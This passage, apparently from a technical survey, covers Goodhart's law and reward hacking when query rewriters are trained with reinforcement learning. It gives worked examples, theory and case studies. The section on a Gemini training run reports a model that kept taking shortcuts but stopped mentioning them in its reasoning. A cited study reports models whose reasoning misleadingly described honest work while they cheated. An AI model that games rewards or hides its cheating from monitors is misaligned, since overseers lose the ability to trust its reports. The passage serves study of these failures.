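| Keyword-rich | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Smooth but empty | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

Before training, the correlation between $P$ and $T$ is 0.62, slightly higher than the correlation between BLEU and human judgement in Anantha and colleagues' study. Training on $P$ then has these effects:

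| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Garbled | Keyword-rich | Smooth but empty | Mean $P$ | Mean $T$ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.340 | +0.156 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.437 | +0.019 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.388 | −0.093 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 1.82 | 0.297 | −0.077 |

At first, training mostly replaces garbled rewrites with keyword-rich or smooth ones, both of which give better answers. Once few garbled rewrites remain, the main choice is between the other two kinds, and the proxy is higher for the kind that gives worse answers. The mean true reward peaks when $\lambda$ is about 1.1. From about 2.5 onwards, the rewriter gives worse answers than it did before training.

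A higher starting correlation doesn't prevent this. Suppose one rewrite in a thousand is smooth but empty and 49.9% are keyword-rich, which gives a starting correlation of 0.99. The mean true reward rises from 0.40 to a peak of 0.74 at a $\lambda$ of about 3.3, then falls to 0.29 by $\lambda = 8$. A developer who inspected 100 rewrites before training would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the smooth but empty rewrites that eventually predominate.

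### Why training on answers can lower BLEU

Covariance is symmetric, so training on $T$ changes the mean of $P$ at the rate $\text{Cov}(T, P)$. If rewrites that lead to better answers tend to have lower BLEU scores, rewarding better answers lowers BLEU, even though the reward doesn't include BLEU.

A warm start can create this situation. If imitating human text changes the shares in the example to 5% garbled, 35% keyword-rich and 60% smooth, the covariance becomes −0.10. Training on the true reward up to $\lambda = 3$ then raises the mean of $T$ from 0.40 to 0.66 and lowers the mean of $P$ from 1.55 to 1.21. Fluency improved answers while smoother text was replacing garbled text, but little garbled text is left, so more fluency now means fewer keywords.

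This would explain the fall in BLEU that Buck and colleagues observed, but their results can't confirm it without the covariance among rewrites of the same clue.

In the idealised calculation, a property's average stays the same as long as its covariance with the reward is zero, though in a real network the average may still drift.

### Selecting for noise

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to fail when people rely on it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

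In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true reward plus an error, $P = T + Z$, and choosing high values of $P$ also selects for high values of $Z$. If $T$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward at a given proxy score is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p] = \mathbb{E}[T] + (p - \mathbb{E}[P])\,\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, a rewrite that scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above the mean in true quality.

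Such an error slows progress but doesn't reverse it. The covariance of $P$ and $T$ is $\text{Var}(T)$, which can't be negative, so the mean true reward keeps rising with $\lambda$. Other errors can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure too far is merely useless, and strong when it is harmful. Long-tailed errors, where very large gaps are comparatively common, make harm more likely.

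An error's effect on training also depends on whether it repeats. If a judge's ratings of the same rewrite vary randomly, reinforcement learning averages out much of the variation, but if the judge overrates a particular phrase every time, each update reinforces that phrase. Small models trained to predict a downstream score, like those in MaFeRw, can make the same error repeatedly.

### Leaving the familiar range

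In extremal Goodhart, training produces rewrites unlike those used to check the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

Sometimes the proxy tracks the true reward only over the range seen before training. Suppose the true reward is $T = P - 0.1P^2$, where $P$ is the proxy. Between $P = 0$ and $P = 1$, this is close to a straight line, so a developer who saw only those values would reasonably conclude that a higher $P$ is better. But $T$ peaks at $P = 5$ and falls back to zero at $P = 10$. The number of specific details in a search query could behave this way, with the first few helping and later ones crowding out the subject.

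The relationship can also hold in one range and change in another. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. The same might happen with a rewriter if the downstream model cuts off its input at a fixed length. Extra context helps up to that length, but the model discards any words beyond it.

### Shared causes and direct manipulation

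Two scores can correlate because something else affects both. Keeping a person's name in a rewrite may raise its BLEU score and also help the downstream system find the answer. Suppose that rewrites with the name have a BLEU of 0.5 and lead to correct answers 80% of the time, while those without it have a BLEU of 0.2 and succeed 20% of the time. If a share $s$ of rewrites include the name, the covariance from this source is

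$$s(1-s) \times (0.5 - 0.2) \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.18\,s(1-s)$$

It is 0.045 when half of the rewrites include the name, 0.016 when 90% do, and zero when all do. Once all of them include it, any remaining differences in BLEU come from other things, such as word order, which may not affect the answer. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as causal Goodhart. In their example, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, and their scores on two tests become less closely related. The training may still have been worthwhile, but there is less reason to keep using one test as a guide to the other.

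The same category includes metric manipulation, which is changing a metric without affecting what it is meant to measure, as when a teacher alters grades. The vague words that raised similarity scores in GRAPE's image searches come close to this.

### Exploitation and an accident at Google

In adversarial Goodhart, someone else responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A model trained on a proxy can follow the same pattern without intentions of its own.

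*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized a reasoning model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid it by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), defines the 61% as the drop in the frequency of terms related to cheating. It also reports that features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common over the same period. Anyone using the reasoning as a proxy for honest work would have seen a large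 improvement while the problem was getting worse.

At the start, the reasoning was a fairly good proxy for shortcut-taking, since the model discussed nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts. Penalising that discussion made the reasoning a weaker proxy. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer graded, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model.

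A KL penalty may have a similar side effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, openly available models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning both with and without a KL penalty. With the penalty, their written reasoning misleadingly described solving the problem properly. One possible reason is that the reference model rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty discourages that text, while the cheating may take only a few tokens and so incur little penalty.

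### When two rewards can never conflict

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any proxy is always safe. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change in behaviour raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other, and unhackable if no such change exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values the rooms equally, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a higher proxy score never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

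Such safe simplifications disappear when behaviour can be random, as a rewriter's is. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all possible policies, two rewards can avoid conflict only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Even a proxy that puts all the individual rewrites in the right order can fail this test. Change the true reward of smooth rewrites in the example from 0.2 to 1, so that $P$ and $T$ rank the three kinds identically, and compare two rewriters:

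| Rewriter | Mean $P$ | Mean $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always keyword-rich | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 45% garbled, 55% smooth | 1.1 | 0.55 |

The second has the higher proxy score but the worse answers. Ruling this out would require $T$ to be a straight-line function of $P$.

The theorem covers every change in behaviour, but training makes only some of them. If no rewrite of a question has a higher $P$ but a lower $T$ than another, the covariance of $P$ and $T$ can't be negative, whatever probabilities the rewriter gives those rewrites. Idealised training on $P$ therefore never lowers the mean true reward for that question, and it wouldn't move from the first rewriter in the table to the second. A real network could still do harm if an update that improves the proxy on one question damages its rewrites of another.

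Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable pair won't necessarily lead to hacking. They also found that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is a proxy that never conflicts with the true reward and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This is relevant to choosing among a few saved checkpoints, but the developer's proxy may not be one that avoids conflict.

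### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward rises and then falls. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the true, or "gold", score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from this gold model, and then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models.

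They plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$, a measure of how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point. They tested reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

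Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning and $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$. If the formulas hold that far, reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at $e \approx 2.7$ times its peak distance, and best-of-$n$ at twice its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted results well up to $n = 60{,}000$.

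"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that well-behaved noise can't be the whole explanation, because such noise would never make the gold score fall. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

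Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most runs. When they added one, the gold score levelled off earlier but was no higher at a given divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. In the idealised calculation, changing $\beta$ also changes where on the curve the rewriter ends up, but not the curve itself. Gao and colleagues caution that their experimental result may be sensitive to their training settings.

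The divergence isn't a reliable way to compare methods, though. Best-of-$n$ has a divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 2.0 for 20 samples, but reinforcement learning needed far more to reach a similar proxy score. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Later work found the same rise and decline in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the logarithm in the formula isn't well established. Correcting for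 response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. None of these curves come from rewriters, so a developer can expect a similar shape but can't use them to predict where the peak will be.

### How much a starting correlation can guarantee

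In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a more practical definition of reward hacking than Skalse and colleagues. The proxy and the true reward need only have a positive correlation $r$ under a base policy, here the untrained rewriter. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy lowers the true reward below its level under the base policy. By this standard, the three-rewrite example shows reward hacking at $\lambda = 3$ but not at $\lambda = 2$, although the answers at $\lambda = 2$ are already worse than at their peak. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict.

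They then derived a minimum for the change in true reward. For a single rewrite per question, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] - \mathbb{E}_0[T]}{\sigma_T} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \mathbb{E}_0[P]}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\right)$$

where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_P$ are the standard deviations before training and

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_q \frac{\pi(q)^2}{\pi_0(q)} - 1$$

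The proxy can be split into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover that is uncorrelated with it before training. Training may raise the leftover instead of the true reward. But the $\chi^2$ divergence limits how far the leftover's average can rise, so any gain in the proxy beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

In the three-rewrite example, this minimum is close to what actually happens.

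| $\lambda$ | $\chi^2$ divergence | Guaranteed change in $T$ | Actual change in $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | at least +0.077 | +0.097 |
| 2 | 3.03 | at least +0.046 | +0.048 |
| 3 | 5.88 | at least −0.045 | −0.043 |

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend training on the proxy minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sigma_P\sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The penalty grows as the correlation weakens. $\chi^2$ increases much more than KL when very rare text becomes more common. If a phrase goes from one output in a million to one in a thousand, it adds about 0.007 to the KL divergence but 1 to $\chi^2$.

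The experiments tested both penalties on a chatbot and several simulations. For the chatbot, a larger reward model again supplied the true reward. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block motorway entrances, which kept the main road moving fast while other drivers waited. In the glucose simulation, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin.

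| Training | Chatbot | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | 16.94 | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | – | −1.15 | −47.6 |

Some form of penalty clearly helps. For the chatbot, the advantage of $\chi^2$ over KL is only 0.13, less than the KL version's standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs. The method in the last row penalises unusual situations as well as unusual actions. This makes no difference for a system that produces one text per input, such as a simple rewriter, but it matters when small changes in behaviour accumulate, as in the glucose simulation. They could also accumulate in a search agent that writes several queries in a row.

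The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A developer could instead get a strength from the formula, but that requires an estimate of $r$, which can be badly wrong if the sample misses rare rewrites. In the version of the example where one rewrite in a thousand is smooth but empty, a sample of 100 will usually contain only garbled and keyword-rich rewrites. Their proxy scores and true rewards correlate perfectly, so the developer would estimate $r = 1$, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

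## When the end-task reward is itself only a proxy

Every formula for training safely on a proxy assumes a true reward to compare it with. Developers of rewriters don't have one. The score they call the end-task reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[s(c(q_x),\, y_x)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of training questions, $q_x$ is the rewrite of question $x$, $c$ is one particular search engine or question-answering model, $y_x$ is the entry in the answer key, and $s$ is the rule that compares the two. Users care whether their own questions get useful answers. The score can rise without any benefit to them because the rewriter exploits a quirk of $c$, because it learns habits that work on $D$ but fail on new questions, or because $s$ gives the wrong mark.

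### A search rewriter trained on an approximate reward

*CONQRR* (Wu, Luan et al., 2021) trained a rewriter to turn questions from a conversation, such as "Who won?", into queries that make sense on their own. It used the QReCC dataset, whose conversations come from three sources. Those from one source, the TREC search evaluations, appear only in the test data, so they show how well the rewriter handles unfamiliar conversations.

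Searching all 54 million QReCC passages for every sampled rewrite would have been too slow, so Wu and colleagues chose one target passage and one distractor for each training question. They pooled the passages for the 64 questions in a batch, at most 128 in total. The reward was 1 if the search system ranked the question's target first in this pool and 0 otherwise. The baseline was the same as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

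The target passage was a weak label, or a guess at the right passage. Wu and colleagues ran the human rewrite through BM25, took the top 100 passages, and picked the one containing the text that best matched the conversation's answer. A passage can share words with that answer without supporting it, so some labels were probably wrong.

They compared three versions of the rewriter. The supervised version only imitated human rewrites. The pure version continued from a supervised model with reinforcement learning alone, and the mixed version kept a small weight on imitation:

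$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = 0.99\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

The table gives MRR with BM25 and with a neural system that matches texts by meaning.

| Rewriter | BM25, all questions | BM25, TREC only | Neural, all questions | Neural, TREC only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.328 | 0.230 | 0.361 | 0.343 |
| Mixed | 0.373 | 0.229 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Pure reinforcement learning | 0.383 | 0.198 | 0.418 | 0.327 |
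| Human rewrites | 0.398 | 0.273 | 0.422 | 0.411 |

The approximate reward worked well on familiar kinds of conversation, where the pure version came close to the human rewrites. On the TREC conversations, the pure version did worse than the supervised one with both search systems. The mixed version matched the supervised one when searching with BM25 and beat it with the neural system.

The TREC result needs some caution because it rests on 371 of the 8,209 test questions. With the neural system, the pure version's recall on them was about the same as the supervised version's. With BM25, its Recall@100 fell from 82.3 to 75.9, but this pure version had learned less from human text before reinforcement learning began. Pure training with BM25 was unstable when it started from the fully supervised model, so Wu and colleagues started it from a model that had seen only 10% of the human rewrites.

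### When the conversation changes topic

Another test suggests why the pure version did worse on unfamiliar conversations. Wu and colleagues split the questions by whether the right passage came from a document used earlier in the conversation (about 4,700 questions) or from a new one (about 1,100). They also tried using the whole conversation as the query, without rewriting. The figures are again MRR.

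| Query | Same topic, BM25 | Same topic, neural | New topic, BM25 | New topic, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 0.620 | 0.551 | 0.154 | 0.179 |
| Supervised rewriter | 0.352 | 0.353 | 0.252 | 0.329 |
| Mixed rewriter | 0.419 | 0.404 | 0.252 | 0.334 |
| Pure reinforcement learning | 0.444 | 0.445 | 0.233 | 0.303 |
| Human rewrites | 0.440 | 0.424 | 0.318 | 0.397 |

While the topic stays the same, earlier answers contain many of the words in the right document, so the whole conversation makes a much better query than a human rewrite. After a change of topic, those words match the wrong document, and the human rewrite does far better.

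The pure version did better than the supervised version on the old topic and worse on the new one, as would be expected of a rewriter that copies more of the conversation. With the neural system, its rewrites for the largest group of conversations averaged 28.2 tokens, compared with 12.1 for human rewrites and 10.9 for the supervised version. They also shared more of their words with the right passage (51.1%, compared with 37.2% for human rewrites). With BM25, its rewrites averaged only 11.2 tokens, so the extra length was partly due to the neural system.

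Length alone doesn't explain the mixed version's success. The supervised rewriter still did worse when Wu and colleagues made its output as long as the mixed version's. They didn't run this test for the pure version, whose rewrites are much longer.

Since people don't tailor their rewrites to a particular search system, imitating them may keep a rewriter from relying too much on one system or one kind of conversation. But imitation lowered overall MRR by 0.010 with BM25 and by 0.023 with the neural system. It also didn't prevent misinterpretations. In one conversation, a user asked about the keto diet, received an answer about the paleo diet, and then asked what the two diets had in common. The mixed rewriter produced a query about what the paleo and stone-age diets have in common, although these are two names for the same diet.

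The choice of training conversations matters too. Coelho and colleagues tested their rewriters on TREC conversations without further training. The one trained on TopiOCQA, a dataset built around changes of topic, did consistently better than the one trained on QReCC.

A rewriter's value also depends on whether the search system can adapt. When Wu and colleagues trained the neural system separately for each kind of query, using the whole conversation as the query outperformed the mixed rewriter even after a change of topic, with an MRR of 0.312 against 0.259. Human rewrites still did best, at 0.380.

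### A reward for questions that can be answered

A model that gives the reward can be accurate on ordinary text and still be a poor judge of what training produces. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, trained a system to write questions about a document. It isn't a rewriter, since it has no original question to preserve, but the training method is similar. They tried three rewards, separately and together:

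- Fluency was based on the perplexity of the question under a language model.
- Relevance was the judgement of a classifier trained to tell real questions from spoiled ones. The spoiled questions belonged to another document or had a name swapped for a wrong one.
- Answerability was the confidence of a question-answering model, SpanBERT, in the start and end of its best answer. The reward didn't check whether that answer was correct.

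People who didn't know which system had written each question then rated questions on 200 documents.

| Training | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 | 13.46 |
| Fluency reward | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 | 15.22 |
| Relevance reward | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 | 14.83 |
| Answerability reward | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 13.95 |
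| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 | 15.41 |

Each reward raised the automatic score it was based on, and BLEU-4 rose in every case, but only the relevance reward improved all three human ratings. Training on answerability made the questions much less answerable, and adding the other two rewards didn't fully reverse this. The original system's questions were 1.44 times as long as the human ones, so much of the rise in BLEU probably came from shorter questions.

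SpanBERT answered human-written questions well, with an F1 of 83.4, but its confidence on the generated questions was typically low whether or not people considered them answerable. It gave high scores to questions about dates, probably because they were common in its training data. The share of questions asking "what year" rose from 11.2% to 45.0% under the answerability reward. SpanBERT gave a high score to "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?", which asks when a book was born, and a low score to a sensible question about which country two New York buildings are in.

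The relevance classifier was trained on mistakes like those the system made, such as naming someone who isn't in the document, which is probably why its scores agreed better with people's ratings. Xie and colleagues recommend checking how well a reward agrees with people's ratings before training on it.

Reader confidence did help Chen and colleagues' rewriter slightly. One likely reason for the difference is that their rewriter had to reword an existing question, whereas Xie and colleagues' system could choose what to ask, so it could raise its reward by switching to questions that made SpanBERT confident.

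### Exploiting the relevance model at TikTok

Similar problems occur in commercial systems. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a TikTok rewriter that rewords a search query using the video the person just watched. The search engine's own relevance model supplied the reward, which was high when a rewrite was a better match for videos people had clicked on than for videos they had ignored.

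The relevance model slightly favours rewrites that share words with the video. During a pilot, the rewriter learned to add clauses covering several things the person might have meant, which matched more of the clicked videos. Its rewrites also reached the 30-token limit more often, but the rewriter was not penalised for this because the relevance model only received the text up to the limit.

All the reward-based measures were still improving. The developers noticed the problem because they also tracked the length of the rewrites and how many hit the limit. They then multiplied the reward by

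$$\min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\, 1\right)^{0.05} \times 0.98^{\,k}$$

where $L$ is the length in tokens, and $k$ is 1 if the limit cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. A rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses only about 3% of its reward, but that was enough. In two training runs on the same week of data, the penalty lowered the share of cut-off rewrites from 82% to 38% and the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens. The match with clicked videos improved too, from 0.374 to 0.394. This is surprising if the extra clauses had been inflating that very score, and the paper doesn't explain it.

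Whether a shortcut counts as exploitation depends on what the rewriter is for. *SAGE* (2025) reports that rewriters often learned to copy the original query, because modern search systems already handle it well. *SAGE* calls this reward hacking and penalises exact copies. But copying is the right choice when no rewrite would do better. TikTok's training instead teaches the rewriter to prefer the original query when the original scores well above every sampled rewrite.

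### Moving a rewriter to another search engine

A rewriter can learn a style that suits only one search system. In *When should I search more*, Wen and colleagues found that rewriters trained with BM25 tended to write a single list of keywords, while those trained with ANCE, a neural search system, tended to write several queries resembling ordinary questions or statements. They conclude that the quality of a query depends on the search system and may not match human intuition.

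*Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) recommends training a separate rewriter for each search system because the systems differ. Its reward combines the rewrite's nDCG on that system with a penalty for wrong formatting and redundant text.

A rewriter can depend even more on the retrieval model when the two are trained together. *CoHyDE* (2026) trains a rewriter jointly with the model that converts texts into vectors for matching. Of all the changes the paper tested, pairing the trained rewriter with a standard version of that model reduced performance the most.

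Other rewriters transfer well. Coelho and colleagues trained theirs with BM25 and then switched to two neural search engines, both of which gave better results than BM25 on every TopiOCQA measure. The rewriter's performance therefore did not collapse, but the neural engines may simply be better than BM25. Measuring the rewriter's own contribution would require testing the same engines with the original questions and with the output of a rewriter trained for each engine.

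Jin and colleagues also found that their search agents generally still worked with a different search engine after training. Search agents have an advantage over simple rewriters here because they can read the results and try another query.

### Remembered answers in the query

A rewriter can also raise its reward by guessing the answer and adding it to the query. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter rewriter for several search tasks. On three sets of factual questions, the reward depended on how high BM25 ranked the first passage containing the reference answer. BM25 matches words, so putting the answer's words in the query is an effective way to find such a passage.

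To measure this, they had another language model check the queries for answers that the rewriter could not have taken from the original question. They then removed those answers and ran the searches again. The table shows how often a passage with the answer appeared in the top five results.

| Question set | Original question | Trained rewriter | Effect of removing remembered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
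| Natural Questions | 43.8% | 57.5% | Performance stayed fairly strong |
| TriviaQA | 66.3% | 73.2% | Performance dropped significantly |
| SQuAD | 57.4% | 59.4% | Little change |

The main text reports remembered answers in 22.1% of queries for Natural Questions, 41.5% for TriviaQA and 4.6% for SQuAD. The appendix reports 33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5%, without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, remembered answers were most common on TriviaQA, where they also accounted for most of the improvement.

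Jiang and colleagues present this as the rewriter adapting to each set of questions. A correct guess helps users because the search engine can find a passage that confirms it, but a wrong guess can bring up passages about the wrong person. The rewriter also can't guess facts it never learned.

The answer key can also reward an outdated guess. In Natural Questions, the expected answer to a question about who is currently the longest-serving Supreme Court justice is Anthony Kennedy, who retired in July 2018. DeepRetrieval searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, when the correct answer was Clarence Thomas. A query that includes Kennedy's name is still more likely to earn the reward.

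Prompted models show the same pattern without any reinforcement learning. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied methods that have a language model write a passage about a claim and then search for evidence with that passage. They checked whether the passage already contained a sentence that followed from the correct evidence. For one method on a large set of claims, it did for 75.8% of the claims. The top five results included 40.5% of the correct evidence for those claims and 23.8% for the others. Searching with the original claims found 31.0%.

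Yoon and colleagues conclude that the methods help, on average, only when the model has already learned the evidence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 31.0% is an average over all claims, and the claims the model has learned little about may be obscure ones that are harder to search for with any method.

Rewriting can also help when the model that writes the queries can't have seen the documents in training. *Better Together* (2026) tested combinations of rewriting methods on invented company documents released in May 2026, long after that model's training data ended. Combining methods produced larger gains on these documents than on the older public question sets.

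Outside information in a query doesn't prove that the rewriter is cheating. *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025) found that even in human rewrites, about 6% of the names and other specific items occur in the right documents or answers but not in the conversation.

### Mistakes in the scoring rule

The rewriter can get no reward even when the search engine finds the right passage and the question-answering model answers correctly, if the answer's wording differs from the answer key. One TriviaQA question asks who founded the theatre where the musical *Hair* opened, and the answer key lists "Joe Papp", "Joseph Papp" and "Joseph Papirofsky". Listing alternatives helps, but no list covers every correct wording.

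| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Papp | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Joseph Papp, an American theatre producer | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Joseph Smith | No | 0 | 0.5 |

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) points out that F1 rewards answers that are substantially correct but worded differently. It does so in this example, but an answer naming the wrong man gets the same score as the longer correct answer. The F1 values use the paper's definition, which ignores capitalization and punctuation.

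Exact match also rewards rewrites that make the question-answering model give shorter answers, even if the longer answers were just as correct. The "What is name" rewrites that shortened BiDAF's answers may have scored higher for this reason.

Adding other terms to the reward can make it even less informative. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for the same type of agent, one of which combined F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any answer in the right format. Its figures are the peaks from one set of training runs.

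| Reward | Highest average reward | Highest share of exact matches in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| F1 with a minimum for correct format | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The agent with the fewest exact matches earned the highest reward, because it also got points for well-formatted wrong answers. The differences in exact match are too small to show that this reward made the agent worse. But the table shows that developers can't compare agents by their training rewards when the reward formulas differ.

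### When strange rewrites are harmless

The style of rewrites arguably doesn't matter if nobody reads them and the answers improve. DeepRetrieval's results on medical literature support this view. Its rewriter learned to write search expressions for PubMed, the main database of medical research, and raised the share of relevant publications found in the first 3,000 results from 10.4% to 65.1%. The training was meant to adapt the rewriter to the search engine its users would use, so it trained on that engine, with a reward that counted publications already known to be relevant.

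Strange text can still be a sign that a better strategy exists. A version that did not reason before writing its queries produced long ones that repeated phrases such as "ovarian atrophy" many times. It found 51.9% of the relevant publications, still far more than the original queries found, but training and testing took over eight times as long.

Strange rewrites are therefore harmless if the downstream system stays the same, users ask questions like those in training, and the scoring rule accurately measures whether a result is good. Developers can test each condition separately.

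| Test | What it would reveal if the improvement disappeared |
|---|---|
| Use another search engine or question-answering model of similar quality | The rewriter depends on one system |
| Use questions from a new source, including changes of topic | The rewriter's habits suit only the training questions |
| Have people judge the answers without seeing the rewrites or automatic scores | The scoring rule is misleading |
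| Remove remembered answers from the queries | The rewriter was supplying the answers itself |
| Use documents newer than the models' training data | The system relied on what the models already knew |

Each test should also include the original questions, because a new search engine may give worse results for every query, regardless of the rewriter's quality.

The question-answering model can also answer from memory. *LastingBench* (2025) describes two checks. One asks the question again without the documents. The other changes the question so that the original answer should no longer be correct. If the model still gives the original answer, it probably isn't using the documents, and any credit the rewriter gets for finding them is undeserved.

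A rewriter that fails with another search engine may still be useful if its own engine never changes, but commercial engines do change. TikTok upgraded its relevance model while its rewriter was in use, which changed both the search results and the reward. The automatic measures left their usual range for one week and then returned, because TikTok was already retraining the rewriter every week.

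## Choosing what to train on and what to report

A developer has to choose training measures before knowing how they will affect the rewriter. It helps to start from the final result and work back to the rewrite.

### From the final result to the reward

The final result should be something a person could check, such as a correct answer with a passage that supports it, or a page of products that fit a shopper's request. If a customer has to confirm that the rewrite says what they meant, readability and unchanged meaning need separate scores.

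The reward should measure that result as directly as is practical. People usually can't judge every rewrite, because GRPO scores several for each question. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes training on 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, or 632,000 rewrites to score.

A language model can judge the rewrites, but the price varies widely between models. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) had models grade answers to medical questions against lists of criteria. Grading 1,000 answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a model with downloadable weights. At those rates, scoring 632,000 rewrites would cost about $84,000 with Opus and about $280 with Gemma.

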